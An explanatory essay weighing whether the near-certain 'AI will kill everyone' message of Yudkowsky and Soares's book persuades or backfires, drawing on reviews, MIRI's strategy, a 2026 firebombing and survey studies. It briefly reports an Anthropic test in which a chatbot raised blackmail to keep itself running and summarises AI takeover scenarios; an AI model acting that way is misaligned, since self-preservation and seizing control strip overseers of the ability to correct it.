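# Does telling people that AI will kill everyone persuade them or backfire?

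## What is the "everyone dies" message, and why did its authors choose it?

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book telling a general audience that AI companies are on course to kill every human being. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. They wrote that if any group anywhere uses "anything remotely like current techniques" to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. They said they were not exaggerating for effect.

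That claim, made with near certainty, is the stark message. Many people who worry about AI prefer a hedged message that AI might cause extinction, perhaps with a probability of about 10%. (Insiders call a person's estimate of that probability their "p(doom)".) Since the book came out, both people who worry about AI and people who don't have argued about whether the stark version wins over the public and policymakers or puts them off. This is mostly a separate question from whether the book is right, because whether a warning persuades people depends on more than whether it is true.

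Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarised the argument for the legal site Lawfare. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do next. Training a system to succeed also tends to make it act as if it wants things, which may not be the things its makers intended. If it also outthinks all of humanity, it wins any conflict. Kraus thought the case vivid but unproven, and the confidence behind it premature. Yudkowsky had once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

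The thesis is conditional on someone building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the default outcome lethal but the situation "not hopeless", since nobody has built superintelligence yet and governments could still prevent it. They therefore call for an international halt. On the book's website they posted an example of the treaty they want, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, noting that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement has fifteen articles. The first, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bars signatories from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. The second sets limits by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10²² operations, governments would monitor the training run. Above 10²³ they would ban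 further training of an existing model, and above 10²⁴ they would ban training altogether. Today's leading models were trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations, so developers would have to stop and return to smaller training runs.

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a more hedged one-sentence statement in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ...", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so people with a p(doom) anywhere from 2% to 99% can sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, as did Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI (2024), in an update on its mission and strategy, counted the statement among the events that had made people take extinction from AI more seriously. This counts in favour of the hedged message, although MIRI later decided that hedging was not enough.

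### From "death with dignity" to a public campaign

The pessimistic tone predates the book. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced online that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to give a powerful AI the goals its makers intend) and that survival was unattainable. His pessimism was real, although the date let readers take the post as a joke. The joking was mostly limited to the title and a closing answer about whether the post was an April Fool's prank.

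"Dignity" had a technical meaning. Yudkowsky measured it in the log odds of humanity's survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the base-2 logarithm of the odds gives a score in bits. Suppose the odds are 1:1000, or about 0.1%, and somebody's work improves them to 1:500, or about 0.2%. As a change in probability this is a tenth of a percentage point, and Yudkowsky remarked that doubling such chances only takes them "from 0% to 0%". On the log scale the gain is

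log₂(1/500) − log₂(1/1000) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Ten gains of that size would bring the odds to 1024:1000, slightly better than even. Anything that raises the score also raises the chance of survival, so Yudkowsky was not telling anyone to stop trying. He was offering a unit that makes small contributions to a nearly lost cause look worthwhile. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, an explainer from the same online community, describes three options for someone who finds that nothing they do makes survival likely. They can change their psychology, which is hard, change their beliefs, which is what people usually call hope, or change their goal, which is what Yudkowsky recommended.

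Many readers heard only the "death" part. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted for the sake of argument that the odds were terrible but still thought the slogan was a mistake because it sounded "demotivating and depressing". When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. He proposed "play to your outs" instead, a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind works out which unlikely draws, or "outs", would still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different mindset, but that the mindset mattered. In the discussion below the post, he reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after constantly hearing from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail. This is a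 secondhand account of one person, and Ladish said he did not know how large the effect was. Others objected that someone trying to save the world, unlike a card player, doesn't know what is in the deck and may mistake a reckless plan for an out.

This was talk among insiders until March 2023, when Yudkowsky made the case publicly in a TIME article responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems. He argued that six months was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike. He wrote that he had felt a "tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry tended to say, when they first heard about the risk, that maybe we should not build it.

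The article was TIME's highest-traffic page for a week, according to MIRI. Traffic doesn't show that readers agreed, but it helped persuade MIRI to put policy and communication ahead of research. The institute had spent two decades mostly on research and on technical audiences, and by its own account its last big research push had largely failed. Its leaders now thought that technical work would not succeed in time, and they had found the public and politicians more receptive than they expected. At a Senate forum in 2023, for example, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present for their p(doom). Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argued, in a dissent that MIRI printed with the update, that stronger technical evidence aimed at regulators, government advisers and the labs was more badly needed than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

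MIRI (2024) followed in May with a communications strategy that aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote that ordinary politics turns strong bills into weak compromises, and that legislators will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative kills them and their children. Advisers had told her to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She declined because other organisations already took that approach, often while agreeing with MIRI in private, because audiences notice when someone is managing them, and because only the full reason would justify so large a request. She accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term. Her list of projects included a short book for general readers with a detailed online reference, and Yudkowsky and Soares published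 something much like this the next year.

Under this strategy, a message could irritate most of its audience and still achieve MIRI's goal if it convinced enough of the people who can order a halt. MIRI would consider the message a failure if everyone liked it but it led only to a reporting requirement.

### The argument for saying it bluntly

The fullest defence of bluntness is Soares, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay from June 2025. The book's website has a shorter one, in the answer by Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*

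The first reason concerns policy. People who fear superintelligence but talk about deepfakes, job losses or AI-assisted bioterrorism are asking for remedies to those problems, and those remedies would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the problems are real and that the solutions overlap a little. But they do not expect the world to respond correctly by chance to a danger nobody has described, and they doubt there is time to lead people to the right response gradually.

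Soares also argues that when people argue for a concern they privately think is secondary, their arguments come out slightly wrong and listeners notice. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for strong rules. They did not, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Senator Ted Cruz was complaining that regulation would set the country behind China, and J.D. Vance that it would entrench the big technology firms. Soares took this as evidence that politicians had never understood the subject to be extinction, since people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than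 annual reports. He admits that the episode fits both readings.

Finally, Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They learn to treat extinction as embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed to mention it. He thinks they take it more seriously when the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious problem that Nobel laureates and lab heads have publicly expressed concern about.

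I would not lump these together, and neither should anyone testing them.

The point about policy doesn't depend on how listeners react. The other two are predictions about their reactions, which Soares supports with anecdotes rather than experiments. His argument supports candour, but it justifies the stark message of the book's title only for people who believe it. He defines courage as saying plainly what one believes the real problem is, and says a speaker can do this while being polite and telling a senator that he need not agree. A speaker with a p(doom) of 25% can meet that standard by saying that the race is reckless and ought to stop. Some of his readers accepted the advice about shame while rejecting the thesis.

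Most of the anecdotes come from Washington. Soares describes a dinner where the boldest warning the worried guests offered was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that he had a much bigger fear, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that the process could start within three years. Yudkowsky and Soares tell what appears to be the same story on the book's site and say that many other frank conversations went well. Soares also cites advance praise for the book from the roughly seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement and one had no time.

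These are reports from interested parties. The essay that describes the dinner also asks readers to pre-order the book, and Soares says he is not free to share all the details of such meetings. He is open about much of the filtering, including that cold emails to celebrities got few replies, most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Even at face value, the evidence is weaker than he suggests. The official at the dinner already held the view, so his remark shows that the guests were needlessly timid around him, not that bluntness converts anyone. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who gave the qualified endorsement, wrote that the proposals deserved serious consideration but that he was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction. Nobody tested whether the same people would have liked a hedged version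 of the book more.

### What would count as working, or as backfiring

Shanahan's answer shows why asking only whether the message persuaded people is too coarse. A message can change what people believe about the danger, how high they rank it among the problems they care about (its salience), which policies they support, and how much they trust the speaker. Any of these can easily change without the others. A voter may agree that AI could kill everyone and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries, and a legislator may find the authors alarmist but vote for limits on AI anyway.

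A message backfires when it has the opposite of its intended effect, which can happen in five ways. The simplest is disbelief, in which the claim sounds so extreme that listeners end up less worried than before. Ladish feared resignation, in which people accept the danger and give up. A survey that measured only belief would count resignation as a success.

Lost credibility can take years to appear, so a study that questions people the day after they hear the message cannot detect it. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update warned that if alignment seemed to make progress, real or not, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. The reply was that MIRI does not rest everything on that one claim, and that it makes the claim because it thinks it is true.

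Partisan division happens when one party adopts the warning and the other rejects it because of who is giving it. Average opinion can stay the same while the two parties' supporters grow further apart in their views.

Violence is the kind of backfire that requires the fewest people. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes by governments enforcing a treaty, and his 2022 post argued against desperate schemes by individuals. Ladish likewise wrote that most violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. One of Ladish's readers agreed that the great majority would take the message well, but worried about the rest because "it doesn't take many". A poll of a thousand people would almost certainly not include anyone who would turn violent.

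## What do reviewers and safety insiders say the message does?

Most reviewers asked whether the book is right. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), wrote that with a claim this large, no other question mattered. Fewer reviewers asked how the message affects people who hear it, and those who did were mostly guessing about an audience they don't belong to. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025) in the magazine Asterisk, wrote that she couldn't guess whether newcomers would find the book convincing. Insiders on the forum LessWrong wondered about this so often that a reader who had barely thought about AI risk wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* to help them. The book had made this reader more worried but had not fully persuaded them.

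### Does near certainty cost credibility?

Many people who take the danger seriously complain that Yudkowsky and Soares claim more than they can defend. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued this in the discussion below Raymond Arnold's *The title is reasonable* (2025). Nanda read them as claiming a better than 98% chance of death if anyone builds superintelligence on the current path. That claim holds only if all the ways it could be wrong add up to less than 2%, so anyone who sees a 5% chance that AIs will turn out to care about humans must reject it. A claim of more than 20% leaves room for far more doubt, and Nanda thought it would support many of the same conclusions. He expected thoughtful readers to "bounce off" the stronger claim, but he still guessed that the book was probably net good.

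Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, said much the same to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in a conversation that Bensinger published below his post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Shlegeris thought weaker claims, such as that the companies are reckless and governments should get involved, were the ones that mattered for decisions. In his view, the book centred on a much stronger claim and failed to justify it, so critics could fairly devote their reviews to attacking that claim.

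Will MacAskill, the philosopher whose short review had provoked Bensinger's post, puts the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1% and 40% and wants society to try many partial remedies at once. He offered an anecdote that is closer to evidence. The year before, he had tried to interest someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person already took the risk of takeover very seriously, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development. They were sure that would never happen and were annoyed to keep hearing an idea they considered dumb. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big factor.

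If he guessed right, the message cost the field a lot of money. But the donor objected to the call for a worldwide halt, not to the probability, so someone who put the risk at 20% and asked for the same halt would presumably have annoyed them just as much. MacAskill said he was "pretty agnostic" about whether the authors' campaign does more good than harm.

The authors mainly reply that they believe what they say. Arnold, a LessWrong writer who puts the chance that everyone would die at about 60%, thought the charge of exaggeration was plainly false because both men have written the same thing for years. A hedged title would have misrepresented their view. He added that they had already tried toning it down for about eight years, after people told them they were bad at public relations. In their view, this led to OpenAI co-opting the movement and starting a race.

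On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't mean the title to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. This is a good defence of their honesty but a weaker defence of the title's persuasiveness, because the friend already knows that poison kills, while most people who hear about superintelligence are still deciding whether it is dangerous.

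The honesty argument also applies only to people who share the authors' confidence. One reader of Soares's essay on courage, who did not believe the thesis, suggested saying just as plainly that the threat to humanity's survival is real and that society should do more about it. Soares disliked people falling back on the weaker message "worry about this even if the chance is tiny", which he thought did a lot of damage.

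MacAskill's review called the risk of takeover "enormously important", yet Bensinger thought he was fairly relaxed about it until MacAskill corrected him. Shlegeris blamed the misreading on Bensinger, while Bensinger expected most readers to make the same mistake. If Bensinger is even partly right, a stark message can backfire by leading worried experts to devote their public statements to whether the risk is 20% or 98%, and the public may conclude that these experts see little to fear. The writer Aella compared these reviewers to scientists who respond to a book about an approaching asteroid by objecting that the asteroid is 20% slower than the book says.

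Much of this is easy to test. Researchers could give one group the near-certain version and another the 20% version, with the same remedy, and ask both how much they trust the speaker. They could also show some readers a critical review by a worried expert and see whether their concern falls. Neither test would detect the kind of slow damage MacAskill describes.

### Attention, and room for moderates

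Few people dispute that talk of extinction gets attention. Jeffrey Ladish, who disliked "death with dignity" in 2022, now tells strangers in bars and Ubers that he thinks we might all die, and says they ask to hear more. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that he recommended this approach to a roomful of online video makers. Another speaker, Drew Spartz, had made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot raised the idea of blackmail to keep itself running. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

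Spartz's video isn't a controlled comparison, and view counts don't show whether viewers agreed. Hank Green's science channel took money from the campaign group ControlAI for an episode that drew 1.8 million views. Green says he takes the warnings seriously, but he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The book's early success needs the same caution, because people who buy and rate a book with this title have chosen to hear its message, and most of the public hasn't. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reported that the book had reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart and second in the UK, with an average rating of 4.8 on Amazon.

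Respectability may matter more than sales. Besides the national security figures whom Soares cites, the book's endorsers include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. An endorsement like his reassures other readers that they can take the subject seriously without looking foolish, though it doesn't show that he accepts the thesis. Arnold showed the book's website to a friend near Washington who had worked for something like a think tank, expecting the friend to find it weird and embarrassing, but the friend just looked worried. This is only one friend's reaction, but many advisers had told MIRI not to expect it.

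The best testimonial comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft and blogged about it before the book was published. Around 2008 he had thought Yudkowsky's worries comically premature. He still thinks doom is much less certain than the book claims, and suspects that its story of an AI covering the Earth with self-replicating machines skips over practical bottlenecks. But he wrote that a reader who agrees with only a quarter of the book will probably finish it convinced that governments must be more cautious. This counts against Nanda's argument, since Aaronson rejected the near certainty without dismissing the book. However, Aaronson has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and he credits events as well as the book for changing his mind. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, had a similar response. According to Mowshowitz, Marcus called the book deeply flawed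 and thought things were "not nearly as worrying" as it claims, but agreed that governments should be more concerned.

Arnold thinks the message is supposed to work by provoking reactions like these. He wants to "smash" the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without seeming absurd, and he doesn't think anyone can do that by making the careful case slightly more forcefully. Political movements often have an extreme wing and a moderate wing that help each other, and he gives Malcolm X and Martin Luther King as an example. If Yudkowsky demands a complete shutdown, someone who asks only for serious international coordination will sound reasonable.

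The extreme wing may also discredit the moderates. For example, MacAskill's donor heard "stop AI" when MacAskill said "AI safety". Mowshowitz concedes that opponents will try to attribute the most extreme demand to everyone, but says that they do so anyway and will invent an extremist if they can't find one. That is plausible for lobbyists, but less so for a sympathetic donor who had no motive to misunderstand.

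Collier rejects the idea that anything which makes people think about AI risk must be good. She thinks details matter because different stories about how AI might take over lead to different policies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier thinks this makes sense only if danger arrives suddenly, from a single system that nobody can monitor or counter, and that the book barely defends this scenario. A reader could therefore come away more worried and support the wrong measures. Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that details do matter, but that other critics had discussed them without losing sight of the big picture. In the discussion, Collier conceded that her wording about runaway self-improvement was inaccurate, but she stood by her claim that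 the book's scenario needs a sharp break between earlier systems and the dangerous one.

A more impatient defender wrote in *This is a review of the reviews*, "The ball is not 'being right,' the ball is survival." The complaint about pedantry is fair, but it doesn't answer Collier, because survival may depend on people supporting the right policy.

Researchers could test the dispute about moderates by showing half their subjects a modest proposal, such as mandatory safety testing, and the other half the same proposal after a call to shut everything down. The second group should support the modest proposal more than the first if Arnold is right, and less if the donor is typical.

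### Science fiction, salesmanship and distraction

Some critics think the message fails earlier than this, because people laugh when they hear it. A subheading in The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". Even friendly readers disliked the style. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* (2025) thought the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger, recommended it to general readers but complained that its takeover story sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". Arnold answered that he didn't know how else a story about a real superintelligence could sound, and that the book kept to technologies with some precedent. He may be right, but readers who have already laughed at the story probably won't consider whether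 its technologies have precedents.

Alexander later faced a harsher version of this objection himself. In autumn 2026, irritated by social media posts from the psychologist Steven Pinker, he challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth and that he had mainly contributed reasonable arguments for doubting the danger. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he had issued the challenge because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on stage, not because he was seeking the truth.

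In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from "AI doom". He opened with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He paired it with Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war. He noted that the year the forecasters had called most likely was about six weeks away, but acknowledged that their median dates were later.

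By Pinker's account, Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Pinker mocked the message even though it was hedged, so lowering Yudkowsky's number, as some people advise him to do, is unlikely to win over committed sceptics. The vivid detail and the date made Alexander's message easy for Pinker to mock. Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a vivid story, but they decline to say when superintelligence will arrive, so their critics have no deadline to wait for.

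A different complaint is that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball (2026) argued that the industry itself imposed the story. If AI is dangerous because its makers are so brilliant, every warning is also a compliment to them. Ball wondered why posts by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had just resigned from Anthropic, set off a political frenzy when Yudkowsky and Soares had said much the same in their book a year earlier. He suggested that unease had been building and that people assume the builders of a technology know best. Coxon had written that those builders believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% over ten years. Both statements are hedged, so if Ball is right about why people listened, who gives the warning may matter more than how certain it sounds. AI's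 considerable progress since the book came out may also help explain the reaction.

The marketing theory is a weak account of the authors' motives, because no company advertises its product by asking for a treaty against it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help the labs, though he thought many of them were too cosy with the companies. But a warning can advertise AI without anyone intending it to. Aaronson pointed out that Yudkowsky's early warnings drew the attention of Elon Musk and Google's founders to the prospect of very powerful AI, and that this attention played a direct role in the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI. He called it one of the greatest ironies of our lifetimes. This is the clearest case of backfire in the debate, and it happened because the audience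 believed AI would be powerful and thought they could handle the danger. That audience was a handful of very rich technologists who could respond by founding a lab, which voters who hear the message today can't do.

Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thought that talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid discussing harms that AI already does. She thought this was true whatever the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX believed when they called for a slowdown in September 2026. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. A commenter on Aaronson's blog had made a similar complaint about the book. Aaronson replied that in 2015 reasonable people had wanted to discuss Facebook's algorithms instead of scenarios they considered ridiculous, in which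 AI would write college essays and become people's therapist.

That reply shows that early warnings can be right, but Lennard doesn't dispute that. Her claim depends on attention being scarce, so that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about surveillance or lost jobs. Some experimenters have tested this by asking people about present harms after they read about future ones.

### Despair and violence

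In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2025), Reason's reviewer feared the consequences if people believed the message. The reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares offer "stasis and despair", and argued that treating AI development as certain mass death would make people more willing to hand control of the technology to governments and large companies, and might invite terrorism.

One of Aaronson's commenters wrote that most people would be content with a quick death by AI, given how the world was going. Aaronson answered that people who are demoralised enough will let the asteroid come, and that he had two children and did not intend to give up. The commenter despaired about the world in general, though, and nothing suggests that the book caused it. Researchers can measure despair by asking readers whether anyone can still do anything about the danger.

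Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the early hours of 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Within two days police arrested two other people over shots fired at the house, but they reportedly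 had no connection to him.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the firebombing on the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". He has an obvious interest in saying so, since political groups backed by OpenAI use the same word for people who want to regulate it. But he could be right that the message can matter. Transformer noted that burning down an executive's house may look like the lesser evil to a young man who believes that everyone will otherwise die. That reasoning will seem stronger to him the more certain he is.

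PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Yudkowsky and Soares had warned readers in a two-sentence footnote that violence would not work, even if they felt desperate. Their thesis is that the danger comes from *anyone* building superintelligence. If so, hurting one executive leaves every other company free to continue, and only governments can stop them all. Perhaps they should have given this point more space than a footnote.

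The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 one-sentence statement, has been strict about such language. It parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

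Transformer drew a different lesson from the attack, arguing that safety advocates had raised fears before building a movement that could turn them into votes and protests, so some of that fear led to violence instead. The article proposed an alliance with people who worry about jobs, children and data centres. It also noted that climate activists have described existential stakes for decades without the violence one would expect if such talk reliably radicalised people. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because few climate campaigners have told their audience that everyone will certainly die.

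Transformer reported that safety insiders condemned the firebombing, and that the people who joked about it and asked where to donate bail money were mostly outsiders angry at billionaires. A broader movement would recruit from those outsiders. Organising might calm them, as Transformer argued, or it might expose them to the much more frightening claim that AI will kill everyone.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes a popular movement for another reason. He fears that it would drop extinction in favour of causes that draw crowds, and would damage the field's reputation for expertise. Researchers could test part of this by telling some people only about extinction and others about extinction, jobs and child safety, then comparing the groups' support for limits on superintelligence. They could also ask whether people who read the stark message are more willing to excuse an attack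 on an executive. But excusing an attack is very different from carrying one out, and a single alleged case can't show whether the message makes attacks more common.

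## What happens when the message is tested?

Studies covering more than 16,000 people have tested warnings about AI and extinction. None compared a near-certain warning with a hedged one while keeping everything else the same. The two that come closest to testing the message that AI will kill everyone seem to contradict each other. In one, extinction was the theme least likely to make people act, while in the other, an hour with Nate Soares made an audience more worried.

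### A weak theme and a persuasive talk

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which short messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time, and so saw each message about three times. A message scored well if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

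Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. The abstract's claim that existential risk came last "across all demographics" overstates the result. It was worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces a ranking, so some theme has to come last, and a low score doesn't mean that it backfired. The ranking could have been the same whether all 18 messages made people keener to act or none did. The researchers varied the theme and the style of appeal, but not how certain the message sounded, so the results don't show whether "everyone will die" does worse than "AI might kill us". Jobs was the winning theme, but people in focus groups rarely connected jobs to politics. They cared a great deal about jobs,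 but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) came closer to testing the stark message itself, because Soares delivered it in person. In March 2026 he spoke for about 13 minutes at a Harvard book event. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after. It asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer both times.

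People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two experts moved down, so the 20% in that row shows very little. The study surveyed people before and after the talk, with no comparison group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. They already put the risk at about 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the true rise was smaller.

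Still, none of the 15 near-newcomers became less worried, which is weak evidence against the fear that the claim sounds too extreme. The average listener finished at 57%, far below the speaker's near certainty. Like Scott Aaronson, people can apparently become more worried without accepting the whole thesis.

Both teams had a stake in the answer. Soares gave the talk, which was about his own book. Two of the four researchers on the other paper work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper uses Seismic's own polling to recommend campaigning on jobs and children. The results don't conflict, because one study measured what people believed after an hour of argument and the other measured which short message they would act on.

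### Why might extinction fail to move people?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, so they protect themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and pushing the reminder away. The researchers therefore expect the book's title to catch people's attention, but they think most people will then dismiss it. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. The third is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

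The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all this from work in other fields. Their survey did not measure anxiety about death or understanding of exponential growth. Its results also fit poorly with the first explanation, that thoughts of death put people off. Messages about children and messages about weapons of mass destruction both beat messages about extinction, though both themes also bring death to mind. When focus groups discussed children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide and whose deaths the press linked to chatbots.

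The second explanation may apply to *AI 2027*, which describes AI progress speeding up towards a date, but it applies less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who give no date. The third explanation fits the ranking best, since most people have a job or know a child.

Making a risk feel personal doesn't always change what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own life after a policy failure, and tests it in two randomised experiments. One was on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and the other on a cyberattack against satellites (894 people). Compared with people who read an expert's story on the same subject, the writers felt closer to the risk by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Their support for the relevant policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations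 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. The science funding group also showed no clear gain over people who had used the system to write about something unrelated.

The effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the subject, much as at Harvard. The researchers had expected attitudes on satellites to change more because the subject is less polarising. If that explains the gap, personal stories about AI will work less well once the parties have taken sides.

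### Do warnings change what people believe?

Hedged warnings also tend to raise people's estimates of the risk, but the size of the rise depends heavily on the method. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis, who surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults before and after they read a news article or watched a video. One video was a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI *could* end the human race. The average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. Georgiadis also asked people to list the most likely causes of extinction, and on average 40% of them moved AI up their list or added it.

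The Observatory exists to raise awareness of such threats, and it designed its measures to detect increases in awareness. It counted people whose estimates fell as showing "no effect", along with people who hadn't changed their minds, so its headcount of people with raised awareness could not reveal a backfire, although the average estimate could still fall. The study also did not measure distress. When a reader objected that success shouldn't mean giving more people nightmares, the reply was that the Observatory had not heard of anyone "stressing out much" afterwards.

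*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports much smaller changes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran four polls with about 570 Americans in total. Each person gave a p(doom) before and after reading one short argument for AI risk. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average started at 24% and rose by about 1.3%.

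In the first poll, each argument was listed with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, and only seven raised it. The sample is small, but the result should worry campaigners, because outside a survey their opponents will supply the counterarguments. At Harvard, Kestin also raised objections, but Soares was there to answer them. A commenter on the AI Impacts post proposed testing whether such answers make a difference by printing a reply after each counterargument.

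AI Impacts also included a fake argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. This makes it hard to treat a 1.3% rise as evidence that people followed the reasoning.

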